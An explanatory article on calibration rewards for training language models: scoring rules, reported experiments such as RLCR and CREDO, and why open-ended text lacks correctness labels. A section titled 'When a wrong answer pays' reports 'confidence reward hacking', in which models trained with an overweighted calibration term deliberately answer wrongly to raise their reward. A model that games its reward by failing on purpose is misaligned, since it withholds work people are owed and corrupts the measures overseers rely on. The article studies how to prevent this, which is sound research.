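# Calibration rewards for language models and the substitutes for missing correctness labels

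## Confidence, calibration and the reward in language-model training

A calibration reward is an extra term in the score used to train a language model. The model gives an answer and a probability that the answer is correct. The extra term raises the score when the probability is high for a correct answer or low for a wrong one. If the training works, a user can trust the stated probability, because about eight in ten answers marked "80% sure" are correct.

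Computing the term requires knowing whether each answer was correct. This is easy for a sum with a known result, but much of what people ask language models to write, such as a summary or an account of a historical dispute, has no record of right and wrong. Researchers have therefore proposed substitutes for this correctness label: the score of a second model that predicts human preferences, the consistency of the first model's answers over repeated tries, or the disagreement among several models. Most of their experiments use open models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), which are small compared with commercial systems. How well a substitute can work depends on how the training procedure uses it.

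### From rollout to update

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes a rollout as the text a model generates from a prompt up to an end-of-text marker. In reinforcement learning, researchers call the model being trained the "policy". Training repeatedly samples rollouts, gives each a reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward rollouts more likely.

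In its simplest form the adjustment follows the direction

(R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where x is the prompt, y the rollout, π(y | x) the probability that the policy gave to that rollout, R its reward, and b a baseline such as the average reward. The gradient ∇ log π points towards parameters that make the rollout more probable. A reward above the baseline moves the policy that way, and a reward below it moves the policy the opposite way. The push applies to the whole rollout, including any confidence the model wrote in it. And R enters the formula only as a number. The update works the same way whether R came from an answer key, a panel of experts or a guess, so a substitute label is easy to plug in, and a bad one causes no error message.

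In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train the reward model to predict which response people prefer. In Roitman's worked example, a policy with 70 billion parameters writes one response to each of 128 prompts, and the reward model gives each response a score, here between 0.2 and 0.95. The trainer subtracts a small penalty for drifting from the model that training started with. It then updates the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which removes the incentive to shift a token's probability by more than about 20% at a time. After a few passes over the batch, the trainer discards the responses because the policy that wrote them has changed, and the next cycle starts with new ones.

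Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the same cycle but replaces the learned reward model with a verifier that returns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise (*Honesty over Accuracy*, 2025). The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. If three of eight rollouts are correct, the baseline is 0.375, so each correct rollout has an advantage (reward minus baseline) of +0.625 and each wrong one has −0.375, before rescaling. *Honesty over Accuracy* notes that the companies behind frontier reasoning models do not document their reward functions, so accounts of RLVR have to rely on published recipes.

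### Three quantities that go by the name of confidence

Token probability is the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. It takes almost no extra computation to obtain, but it measures how likely the wording is at that point in the text, not how likely the answer is to be true. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. They used five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets. The answers had an average token score of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them.

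Another substitute for correctness labels is how often a model repeats an answer. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI models the same question 100 times and measured how often the most common answer came up. The share of samples that agree is called self-consistency. For o1-preview, a 2024 reasoning model, this share roughly matched the accuracy of the answer. Answers were counted by matching text strings, which works for the names and dates in that test but would work poorly for a page of prose.

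The remaining one is stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, which the model writes as part of its response. Wei and colleagues asked models for a best guess and a percentage confidence, and every model they tested was overconfident. The scale can also use words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offered models ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each tied to a tenth of the probability scale. Because stated confidence consists of ordinary tokens, a reward can train it directly, as the calibration rewards described above do.

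Token probability, the recurrence of an answer across samples, and the confidence a model writes down can disagree about a single answer. A model may give the same wrong date in 100 tries out of 100 and write "60%" next to it each time. Reinforcement learning also tends to make the first two worse measures of doubt, even when it works as intended. Take a yes/no question on which the evidence favours "yes" at 70%. A policy that always answers "yes" is right 70% of the time, while a policy that answers "yes" in 70% of its rollouts and "no" in the rest is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A reward for correctness therefore favours always answering "yes", and after training neither the token probability nor the recurrence of the answer reflects the 30% chance of "no". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints histograms from OpenAI that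 fit this explanation. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's token probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning. A written number can still express the 30%, provided that training rewards the model for writing it.

### Calibration and ranking on ten answers

Kalai and colleagues explain calibration using the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, of the answers a language model gives with confidence q, a fraction q should be correct. Calibration is therefore a property of a collection of answers and cannot be judged from a single answer.

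The table below holds ten answers, six correct and four wrong, with the confidences that three imaginary models attach to them.

| Answer | Correct? | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | yes | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | yes | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 4 | yes | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 5 | no | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 6 | yes | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
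| 7 | yes | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 8 | no | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 9 | no | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 | no | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| **ECE** (lower is better) | | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Brier score** (lower is better) | | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| **AUROC** (higher is better) | | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. In each bin it takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and it averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Model A has six answers at 0.95, all correct, for a gap of 0.05, and four at 0.85, all wrong, for a gap of 0.85. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. Model B has a single bin with confidence 0.60 and accuracy 0.60, so its error is zero. (Ten answers are far too few to estimate ECE in practice, and real studies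 use hundreds or thousands.)

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A has an AUROC of 1 despite being badly miscalibrated, because every correct answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its confidence helps a user choose between answers no better than a coin flip would.

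A's fault is easier to repair. Replacing 0.95 with 1 and 0.85 with 0 reduces the ECE to zero without changing the order of the answers. Relabelling cannot repair B's fault, because B gives all ten answers the same confidence. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), penalizes both faults. C has the best Brier score because it is calibrated and also sorts the answers into a better and a worse half.

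Measurements on real models also show that good ranking and good calibration don't always occur together. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several paragraphs. The token probability of the model's answers ranked them fairly well (AUROC 0.72) but had a large calibration error (ECE 0.36). A simple classifier applied to the model's internal state had a much smaller calibration error (ECE 0.10) but ranked answers barely better than chance (AUROC 0.55). In Kim and Kang's tests, stated confidence resembled a milder form of model A, with an average AUROC of 0.702 and an ECE of 0.433.

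ECE also uses absolute gaps, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, add a signed measure, average confidence minus accuracy, which for model A is 0.91 − 0.60 = 0.31. Across eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, they found that stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy was 79%.

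### What a right-or-wrong reward does to doubt

Suppose a policy has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess earns 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai and colleagues show that under such grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. They compare it to a school exam with no marks for blanks, and found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed graded this way.

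A right-or-wrong reward does not penalize a model for stating low confidence in its answer. "Paris, 55%" and "Paris, 99%" earn the same reward, as do a wrong answer at 55% and one at 99%, so the reward does not train the model to state its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues trained an RLVR model with a reward for correct answers only and asked for its confidence after training. On HotpotQA, the numbers it gave had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level. An RLHF reward does depend on how an answer sounds, but it may not encourage better calibration. The reward models tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) scored wrong answers higher when they were stated flatly than when they expressed some doubt.

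One remedy is to penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a threshold t, then giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%. This teaches a model when to abstain, whereas a calibration term trains it to report the probability that its answer is correct. Both methods require the trainer to know which answers were wrong.

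### When somebody needs the label

There is some confusion about when correctness labels have to be available. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) suggests adding a calibration penalty to RLHF, equal to the distance between the token probability of the chosen option and its correctness. Sahoo writes that the penalty "requires access to ground truth labels at inference time", which open-ended generation rarely provides, and that self-consistency or disagreement in an ensemble of models might serve instead. The proposal appears in the appendix of a workshop paper and is untested.

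The penalty needs its label "at inference time", which here means during training, whenever a rollout receives its reward. Inference means running a model to produce output. Most people associate it with deployment, when the public is using the finished product, but training by reinforcement learning also consists largely of inference. Roitman puts the generation of rollouts at 60 to 70% of the running time of RLHF.

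Each training cycle produces new rollouts, so a fixed set of graded answers soon stops being useful, and the trainer needs a way to grade the new answers. For short factual questions, an answer key is enough. Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 HotpotQA examples and compared each answer with the stored one character by character, so a single reference answer could label any number of rollouts.

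A trained model needs no correctness label to state a confidence, because it generates "70%" the same way it generates any other text. Labels are needed again if the developer keeps computing the reward in deployment. One such use is best-of-N selection, in which the system generates N answers and shows the user the one with the highest reward. If that reward included a calibration term, the system would have to know which answers were correct, and it could then pick a correct one without computing the reward. Working systems select by a reward model's score or by the stated confidence, neither of which requires a label. The other use is continued training on users' conversations, where every new rollout needs a reward but users' questions come without reference answers.

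Checking whether a model's stated confidence is calibrated requires knowing which of its answers are correct. ECE, the Brier score and AUROC all use the "Correct?" column, and without it nobody could tell from the table that model A is overconfident. Developers can check calibration on a sample of questions with known answers and hope that the result carries over to the rest, but findings from Michael and colleagues suggest that it may not. Nearly all the models they tested were underconfident on SciQ, a set of science questions, but the models tended to be overconfident on logic problems from the American law-school admission test. When asked to guess a person's age at death to within a year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, while the true probability was 9.6%.

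## Adding a calibration term when answers can be checked

If every training question has a stored answer, the trainer can mark each rollout as soon as the policy has written it, so the reward can depend on the stated confidence as well as on the answer. Damani and colleagues built such a reward and called it RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The policy writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

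R = c − (q − c)²

where c is the correctness label, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first part is the usual RLVR reward, and the part subtracted from it is the Brier score of that one answer. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², which lies between 0 and 1. A wrong answer earns −q², which lies between −1 and 0. Under this reward "Paris, 99%" and "Paris, 55%" no longer earn the same. If Paris is right they earn 1.00 and 0.80, and if it is wrong they earn −0.98 and −0.30.

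### Why the true probability earns the most

The policy writes q before the trainer compares the answer with the key, so training responds to the average reward. For an answer with probability p of being correct, the average is

p · [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) · q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misstating the confidence. It is zero when q = p and grows equally fast whether q moves above or below p.

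If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, a policy that states a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99 when the answer is right and −0.81 when it is wrong, for an average of −0.27. Stating 0.3 earns 0.51 or −0.09, for an average of 0.09. Stating 0 always earns 0, which is better on average than stating a confidence more than twice the true probability.

(Strictly speaking, an answer is either right or wrong once the policy has written it. Here p means how often answers like this one are right, given everything the network can pick up about the question and its own attempt.)

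Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, meaning that its average is best when the stated probability is the true one. This property depends on the square. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and c, then at p = 0.3 the average penalty would be 0.42 for stating 0.3 and only 0.30 for stating 0, so training would push every confidence to 0 or 1. Sahoo's proposed penalty for RLHF has this flaw if its "distance" means an absolute difference.

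The other part of the formula, p², concerns accuracy. A policy that states its confidence correctly receives an average reward of p², which rises with p. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct receives 0.25 on average, and one with a 30% chance receives 0.09. The calibration term therefore gives the policy no incentive to choose the worse answer.

Compared with a reward for correctness alone, RLCR shifts the incentive for accuracy from hard questions to easy ones. Raising the chance of success on a hard question from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the correctness-only reward but only 0.0075 to the RLCR reward. Raising it on an easy question from 90% to 95% adds 0.05 to the correctness-only reward and 0.09 to the RLCR reward.

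### Results on HotpotQA and mathematics

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO with 32 rollouts per prompt. Each rollout had to contain the reasoning, the answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and the confidence, in that order. A separate format reward encouraged this layout. They left out GRPO's usual division by the spread of rewards within the group because they thought this might help the policy learn from extreme miscalibration.

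The HotpotQA questions come with paragraphs to read, and the researchers removed some of this evidence to create uncertainty. One third of the 20,000 training questions kept both paragraphs needed for the answer, one third kept only one, and the rest kept neither. For mathematics, they selected 15,000 of the more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math. They used only problems with numerical answers, because the automatic checker makes mistakes on other kinds of answer that can destabilize training.

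The table compares RLCR with the untrained base model, with ordinary RLVR, and with RLVR plus a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are correct. The mathematics columns show averages over three test sets.

| Method (Qwen2.5-7B) | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Mathematics accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
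| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| RLVR and a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA and from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics, with almost no change in accuracy. The HotpotQA test has 1,000 questions, so the 0.9-point accuracy gap is within sampling noise. Nearly all of the RLVR model's stated confidences were between 0.9 and 1, while the RLCR model's covered the whole range and were most often between 0.4 and 0.8.

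RLCR improved ranking less than calibration. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, not far below the score of about 0.24 that a model would get by giving every answer a confidence of 0.62. On mathematics, the separate classifier ranked answers clearly better than RLCR, though it requires running a second large model each time. RLCR caught up (AUROC 0.78) when the researchers fine-tuned the policy beforehand on 500 worked examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

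Another check is whether the policy's confidences in mutually exclusive answers to the same question add up to no more than 1. For example, the policy might answer "1912" in some rollouts and "1915" in others. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals clustered around 1.

Damani and colleagues separated the gain due to the reward from the gain due to asking the model to write about its doubts. They added the written analysis to the RLVR model and removed it from the RLCR model at test time.

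| HotpotQA | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 63.0% | 92 | 0.37 |
| RLVR with analysis | 62.3% | 224 | 0.34 |
| RLCR without analysis | 61.7% | 113 | 0.09 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 249 | 0.03 |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the RLVR model to discuss its uncertainty more than doubled the length of its output and barely reduced the calibration error. The RLCR model was still fairly well calibrated without writing an uncertainty analysis. But it had written such analyses throughout training, so the test doesn't show how well calibrated a model trained without them would be.

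The result carried over to other models, though the size of the improvement varied. Calibration error fell from 0.38 to 0.09 on OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 on the newer Qwen3-8B. Accuracy dropped by less than one point on both models.

Later reruns by other groups found a clearer loss of accuracy. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports 54.8% accuracy for RLCR against 56.9% for RLVR when Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics and tested on problems that included competition questions. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the gap was much larger, 52.1% against 59.5%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps of two to three points for Qwen3-8B on mathematics and programming. Both papers propose a rival method, and researchers seldom tune a baseline as carefully as its inventors did. Still, the weaker incentive on hard questions would be expected to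 lower accuracy, so it seems safer to assume a small loss than none.

### Training only the confidence

Another way to protect accuracy is to train only the model's stated confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) had the model generate an answer first, then treated that answer as a fixed part of the prompt. The model next wrote a confidence from 0 to 10. Only the tokens of that number contributed to the gradient, so the reward could not favor a different answer.

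The reward is the logarithmic scoring rule. If q is the confidence divided by ten, a correct answer earns log q and a wrong one earns log(1 − q). For an answer with probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p, and the curve bends downwards everywhere, so q = p is the maximum. The logarithmic rule is therefore also proper, but it penalizes confident wrong answers far more than the Brier score does. A wrong answer at confidence 9 earns −2.3, and one at confidence 10 would earn negative infinity.

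To avoid an infinite penalty, Bani-Harouni and colleagues limit q to the range from 0.001 to 0.999, which caps the penalty at 6.9. The formula printed in the paper does not apply the upper limit to wrong answers, so a reimplementation needs to use the limits given in the text. On their eleven-point scale, "10" has a higher expected reward than "9" only if the answer has at least a 97.8% chance of being right. With a Brier score, the threshold would be 95%.

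They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with PPO on trivia questions from TriviaQA, counting an answer as correct if its words overlapped enough with a reference answer. The calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02, and the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. Accuracy stayed at 63.1%, although training the confidence could have affected the answers because both come from the same parameters. For the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the calibration error after training was larger, between 0.13 and 0.15.

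Freezing the answer also prevents the training from improving it. A developer who also wants better answers has to run ordinary RLVR first, and that order may make the calibration training less effective. Damani and colleagues tried it on HotpotQA, starting from their RLVR model and applying a Brier reward only to the analysis and the confidence. The calibration error fell to 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR. They suspect that after RLVR the model's outputs varied too little for further reinforcement learning to work well.

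### When a wrong answer pays

Once the answer is part of the training, the size of the calibration term matters a great deal. Suppose a developer cares about calibration and doubles its weight, so that the reward is c − 2(q − c)². For a policy that states its confidence correctly, the average reward is now

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

This is negative whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.3, a sincere attempt with well-calibrated confidence earns −0.12 on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, such as "Unknown", earns 0 if the policy gives it a confidence of 0. The best policy under this reward therefore answers wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right is less than half. For a general weight k, the break-even point is p = 1 − 1/k. With a weight of 3, a deliberate wrong answer earns more than a sincere attempt whenever p is below 2/3, and with a weight of 1 or less it never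 does.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and work out which rewards are immune to it. They write f(q) for the reward of a correct answer with confidence q, and g(q) for that of a wrong one. A safe scheme must satisfy these requirements:

- Higher confidence earns more on correct answers and less on wrong ones.
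- The best confidence to state is the true probability.
- The average reward of a policy that states the true probability rises with that probability.

Their first theorem turns this list into a test that takes a few lines of algebra. Slightly rearranged, the test requires a nonnegative function m(q) such that f′(q) = (1 − q) · m(q) and g′(q) = −q · m(q). It also requires f(0) ≥ g(0).

If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward changes with the stated confidence q at the rate m(q) · (p − q). The reward rises while q is below p and falls once q is above it, so it is highest when q equals p. A calibrated policy's reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). This difference can only increase as p grows, so if it isn't negative at p = 0, the reward never falls as p rises.

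RLCR passes the test with m = 2 and f(0) = g(0) = 0, so it has no margin: at zero confidence, correct and wrong answers earn the same reward. Doubling the Brier weight gives f(0) = −1 and g(0) = 0, so at zero confidence a correct answer earns less than a wrong one. Rewarding correctness alone passes a weaker version of the test with m = 0. The model then has no incentive to answer wrongly, but its stated confidence doesn't affect its reward.

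Damani and colleagues had already proved part of this. Their reward is a fixed bonus for correctness minus a proper score. The bonus must be at least as large as the largest amount by which the penalty on a correct answer can exceed the penalty on a wrong one at the same confidence. For the Brier score that amount is 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic rule it has no upper limit, because the penalty on a correct answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 0. No finite bonus makes the unclipped logarithmic rule safe unless the trainer holds the answer fixed, as Rewarding Doubt does.

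They also removed the correctness bonus from RLCR and trained the whole rollout on the Brier score alone. The model reached the optimum by giving empty or trivial answers with confidence 0. Its accuracy was zero, but its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect 0.00. In a guessing game with five possible outcomes and at most five past draws to go on, a logarithmic term caused the same collapse even with the correctness bonus, while the Brier term gave 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. A developer who compared only calibration would have chosen the collapsed model over the one trained with the Brier term.

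On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic term gave only slightly lower accuracy than the Brier term in their experiments (59.5% against 62.1%), which left open whether the problem occurs outside toy games. Tan and colleagues found that it does. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs randomly removed from each question. Questions that lost relevant paragraphs are harder. The accuracies by difficulty were as follows.

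| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness plus 0.19 × logarithmic score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

With the doubled Brier weight, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts for a policy that fails deliberately where its chances are poor. The full logarithmic term rewards deliberate failure up to p = 0.65, and it reduced accuracy further. The last row uses the same logarithmic rule with a weight small enough to be safe for all confidences above 1/203. Accuracy held up, and Tan and colleagues suggest clipping confidence at that value to make the rule safe throughout.

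The failure did not appear everywhere the theory allows it. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, doubling the Brier weight reduced accuracy from 53% to zero even on the easy questions. On the hard problems of Big-Math it changed almost nothing, although the model solved only about 32% of them. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy samples, so training never steers a model that always attempts an answer towards "Unknown, 0%", even though that response earns more. Tan and colleagues leave the question open. The absence of collapse in one run with an unsafe reward is therefore weak evidence that a longer run or a different dataset would also avoid collapse.

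### Calibration terms as mixtures of abstention thresholds

"Unknown, 0%" closely resembles an honest refusal to guess. Kalai and colleagues, whose argument also appeared in *Nature* in 2026, propose announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.5 the deduction is 1 point, so a model scores better on average by abstaining whenever it has less than an even chance of being right. Doubling the Brier weight produces the same break-even point, but without an announced threshold, and the developer probably wanted the model to attempt an answer.

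A single threshold is not enough to teach a model to state probabilities. Damani and colleagues trained one model with a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for wrong answers. This also sets the threshold at 0.5, because answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. When they then prompted the model to answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, not much better than the 0.37 for plain RLVR.

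Using many thresholds solves this. Building on earlier work by other groups, Tan and colleagues treat a stated confidence q as an instruction to answer at every threshold below q and abstain at every threshold above it. The reward is the total score over all thresholds, each weighted by a function w(t). A correct answer adds w(t) to the reward for every threshold t up to q, and a wrong answer subtracts w(t) · t/(1 − t) over the same range.

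With the weights w(t) = 2(1 − t), the correct-answer total is the integral of 2(1 − t) from 0 to q, which equals 1 − (1 − q)². The wrong-answer total is minus the integral of 2t over the same range, which equals −q². These are the two RLCR rewards. Training with RLCR is therefore equivalent to giving the model Kalai and colleagues' quiz with a hidden random threshold, where low thresholds are more likely than high ones, and having it answer only when its stated confidence exceeds the threshold.

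Tan and colleagues prove that the equivalence is general. Every mixture with non-negative weights passes the weaker form of their safety test, and every scheme that passes is such a mixture, possibly with a constant added to each of the two rewards. The constant for correct answers must be at least as large as the one for wrong answers. The penalties for wrong answers and the calibration term therefore belong to one family of methods, and choosing among them means choosing which thresholds matter most.

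That choice affects whether the remaining errors tend towards overconfidence or underconfidence. RLCR penalizes overstating a probability by 0.2 as much as understating it by 0.2. Weighting all thresholds equally penalizes overstatement more, because the high thresholds carry heavy penalties. Tan and colleagues tested a range of safe schemes on Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and a small Gemma 4 model. The schemes that penalize overstatement more generally produced less overconfident models. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath-103K, where many outputs had an invalid format. A developer of a medical system might reasonably prefer a model that errs towards underconfidence.

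Passing the test does not guarantee full accuracy. On DeepMath-103K, the scheme with equal weights reduced accuracy on easy questions from 53% to 33%, even though it gave no incentive to answer wrongly. The reason may again be that it gives little reward for attempting hard questions. At p = 0.4, a calibrated policy receives a reward of 0.40 under correctness alone, 0.16 under RLCR and 0.09 under equal weights. Random variation in the rewards could easily obscure such a small gain.

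### Training the confidence by direct gradient

All of the rewards above share an inefficiency. The policy samples text such as "0.7", the trainer turns it into a number and computes a reward, and the update makes that text more or less likely. The reward doesn't show whether 0.6 would have been better, so the policy can learn this only if another rollout contains 0.6.

Fan and colleagues (September 2026) identify two problems with this arrangement. First, sampling adds noise. If the sampled confidence has variance v, the expected squared error increases by exactly v. Second, the models use very few confidence values in practice. On mathematics, their RLCR model's confidences provided only 15 usable cut-offs for deciding which answers to accept, and correct and incorrect answers often had the same confidence.

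CREDO reads the confidence from the network without sampling it. It reserves two vocabulary tokens, H and L, for a fixed position at the end of each rollout. The confidence is the probability of H divided by the combined probability of H and L. This ratio is a differentiable function of the network's parameters, so the trainer can minimize the squared error between the confidence and its target by following the exact gradient, as when training a classifier. The usual RLVR reward still trains the answer. Because that reward does not include the calibration error, the policy gains nothing by deliberately answering wrong.

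The correctness label is still necessary. The target for each rollout mixes its own label with the share of correct rollouts for the same question. If three of eight rollouts are correct and the two parts are weighted equally, the target is 0.69 for a correct rollout and 0.19 for a wrong one. Mixing makes the target less noisy, but the optimum is no longer quite the probability that this particular answer is right, because it also depends partly on the difficulty of the question. For an answer with a 90% chance of being right, on a question that the policy gets right 40% of the time, the paper's formula gives an ideal confidence of about 0.68.

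Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with CREDO on mathematics and on programming, and report better accuracy and calibration than RLCR in both. When CREDO answered only the half of the mathematics questions on which it was most confident, 98.6% of its answers were correct, against 95.2% for RLCR. CREDO also offered 372 usable cut-off points. To test the effect of sampling, the researchers replaced the trained RLCR model's sampled confidence score with an average over the digits it might have written. The AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.83 to 0.85, while the ECE stayed at 0.16. Averaging out the sampling noise therefore improved the ranking slightly but did not fix the model's poor calibration.

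In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about models that choose from a fixed list of options. They argue that when the labels are known, a developer can use a proper scoring rule directly as the training loss and reach the same optimum as with a reward, without the reward's variance. Their system sorts court letters for a public legal office and generates no text. In a language model, the confidence can be trained this way but the answer cannot, because the policy still has to sample an answer before anyone can mark it.

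Lee and Lee's RL-ARC, from October 2026, keeps the sampled text and adds a second confidence value, so the policy outputs a for its confidence in the answer and r for its confidence in the reasoning behind it. The reward is the RLCR reward minus a weighted penalty, which is (a − r)² for correct answers and r² for wrong ones. On mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC reached 56.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.18, compared with 54.8% and 0.22 for RLCR in the same tests.

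With the added penalty, the combined reward is no longer proper. When both weights are 1 and the true probability is 0.5, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of 0.4. This bias towards lower confidence may be useful for models that are usually overconfident, but it removes the guarantee that a perfectly trained model would be calibrated. That guarantee may matter less than it seems at this scale, since none of the models described here came close to the optimum on every dataset.

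### Use in commercial models

It is unclear whether any frontier laboratory trains its models with a calibration term. *Honesty over Accuracy* pointed out that these companies do not document their reward functions, so the lack of a public statement is weak evidence either way. The closest link to a large developer is Fan and colleagues' paper, several of whose authors work at Alibaba's Qwen unit. The paper reports experiments on the already released Qwen3-8B but does not describe how Alibaba trains its own releases.

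TypeSafe, a smaller company, sells a model called Jev that answers typed questions with probabilities. According to Antunes and colleagues, TypeSafe calls its training objective "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions". The company has published neither the method nor the architecture, so outsiders can't tell whether the reward resembles RLCR.

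## Why open-ended generation lacks the label

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of the Formula One car designer Rory Byrne, and a trainer wants to compute the RLCR reward, c − (q − c)². The model can state a confidence q as easily as it can for a trivia answer, but the trainer also needs c, which is 1 if the biography is correct and 0 if it isn't. Tan and colleagues assume in their proofs that every question has a "well-defined set of correct answers", which this request lacks.

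*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites usage data from Chatterji and colleagues to put open-ended generation, such as creative writing, advice, brainstorming and explanations, at 56.4% of language-model use.

### What stands between a biography and its label

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) gave the Byrne request to a version of Llama 2 7B that they had trained to express its confidence in words. Its answer gave 75% confidence that Byrne had been chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, expressed uncertainty about whether he came from Ireland or Scotland, and presented his profound impact on Formula One cars as certain. In fact, Byrne was chief designer at Ferrari but never worked for McLaren, and he comes from South Africa.

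Most biographies have no reference answer like those in HotpotQA, and one would not help much, because two good biographies of the same person may share no sentences and may even cover different facts. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to introduce the film *The Godfather*. One model may write about the plot and another about the cast or the awards, so it is hard even to compare how well the two express uncertainty.

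A long response also mixes true and false claims. If a biography contains 20 claims that are each 90% likely to be true, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A label for the whole response would be 0 about 88% of the time. A calibrated model would report 12% confidence in a text that is mostly right, and the reader would not know which claims to distrust. Declining to answer is no better. In *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), an abstention method used as a baseline lowered Qwen3-8B's average score on five long-form benchmarks from 65.6 to 30.2. The score combines the share of supported claims with their number.

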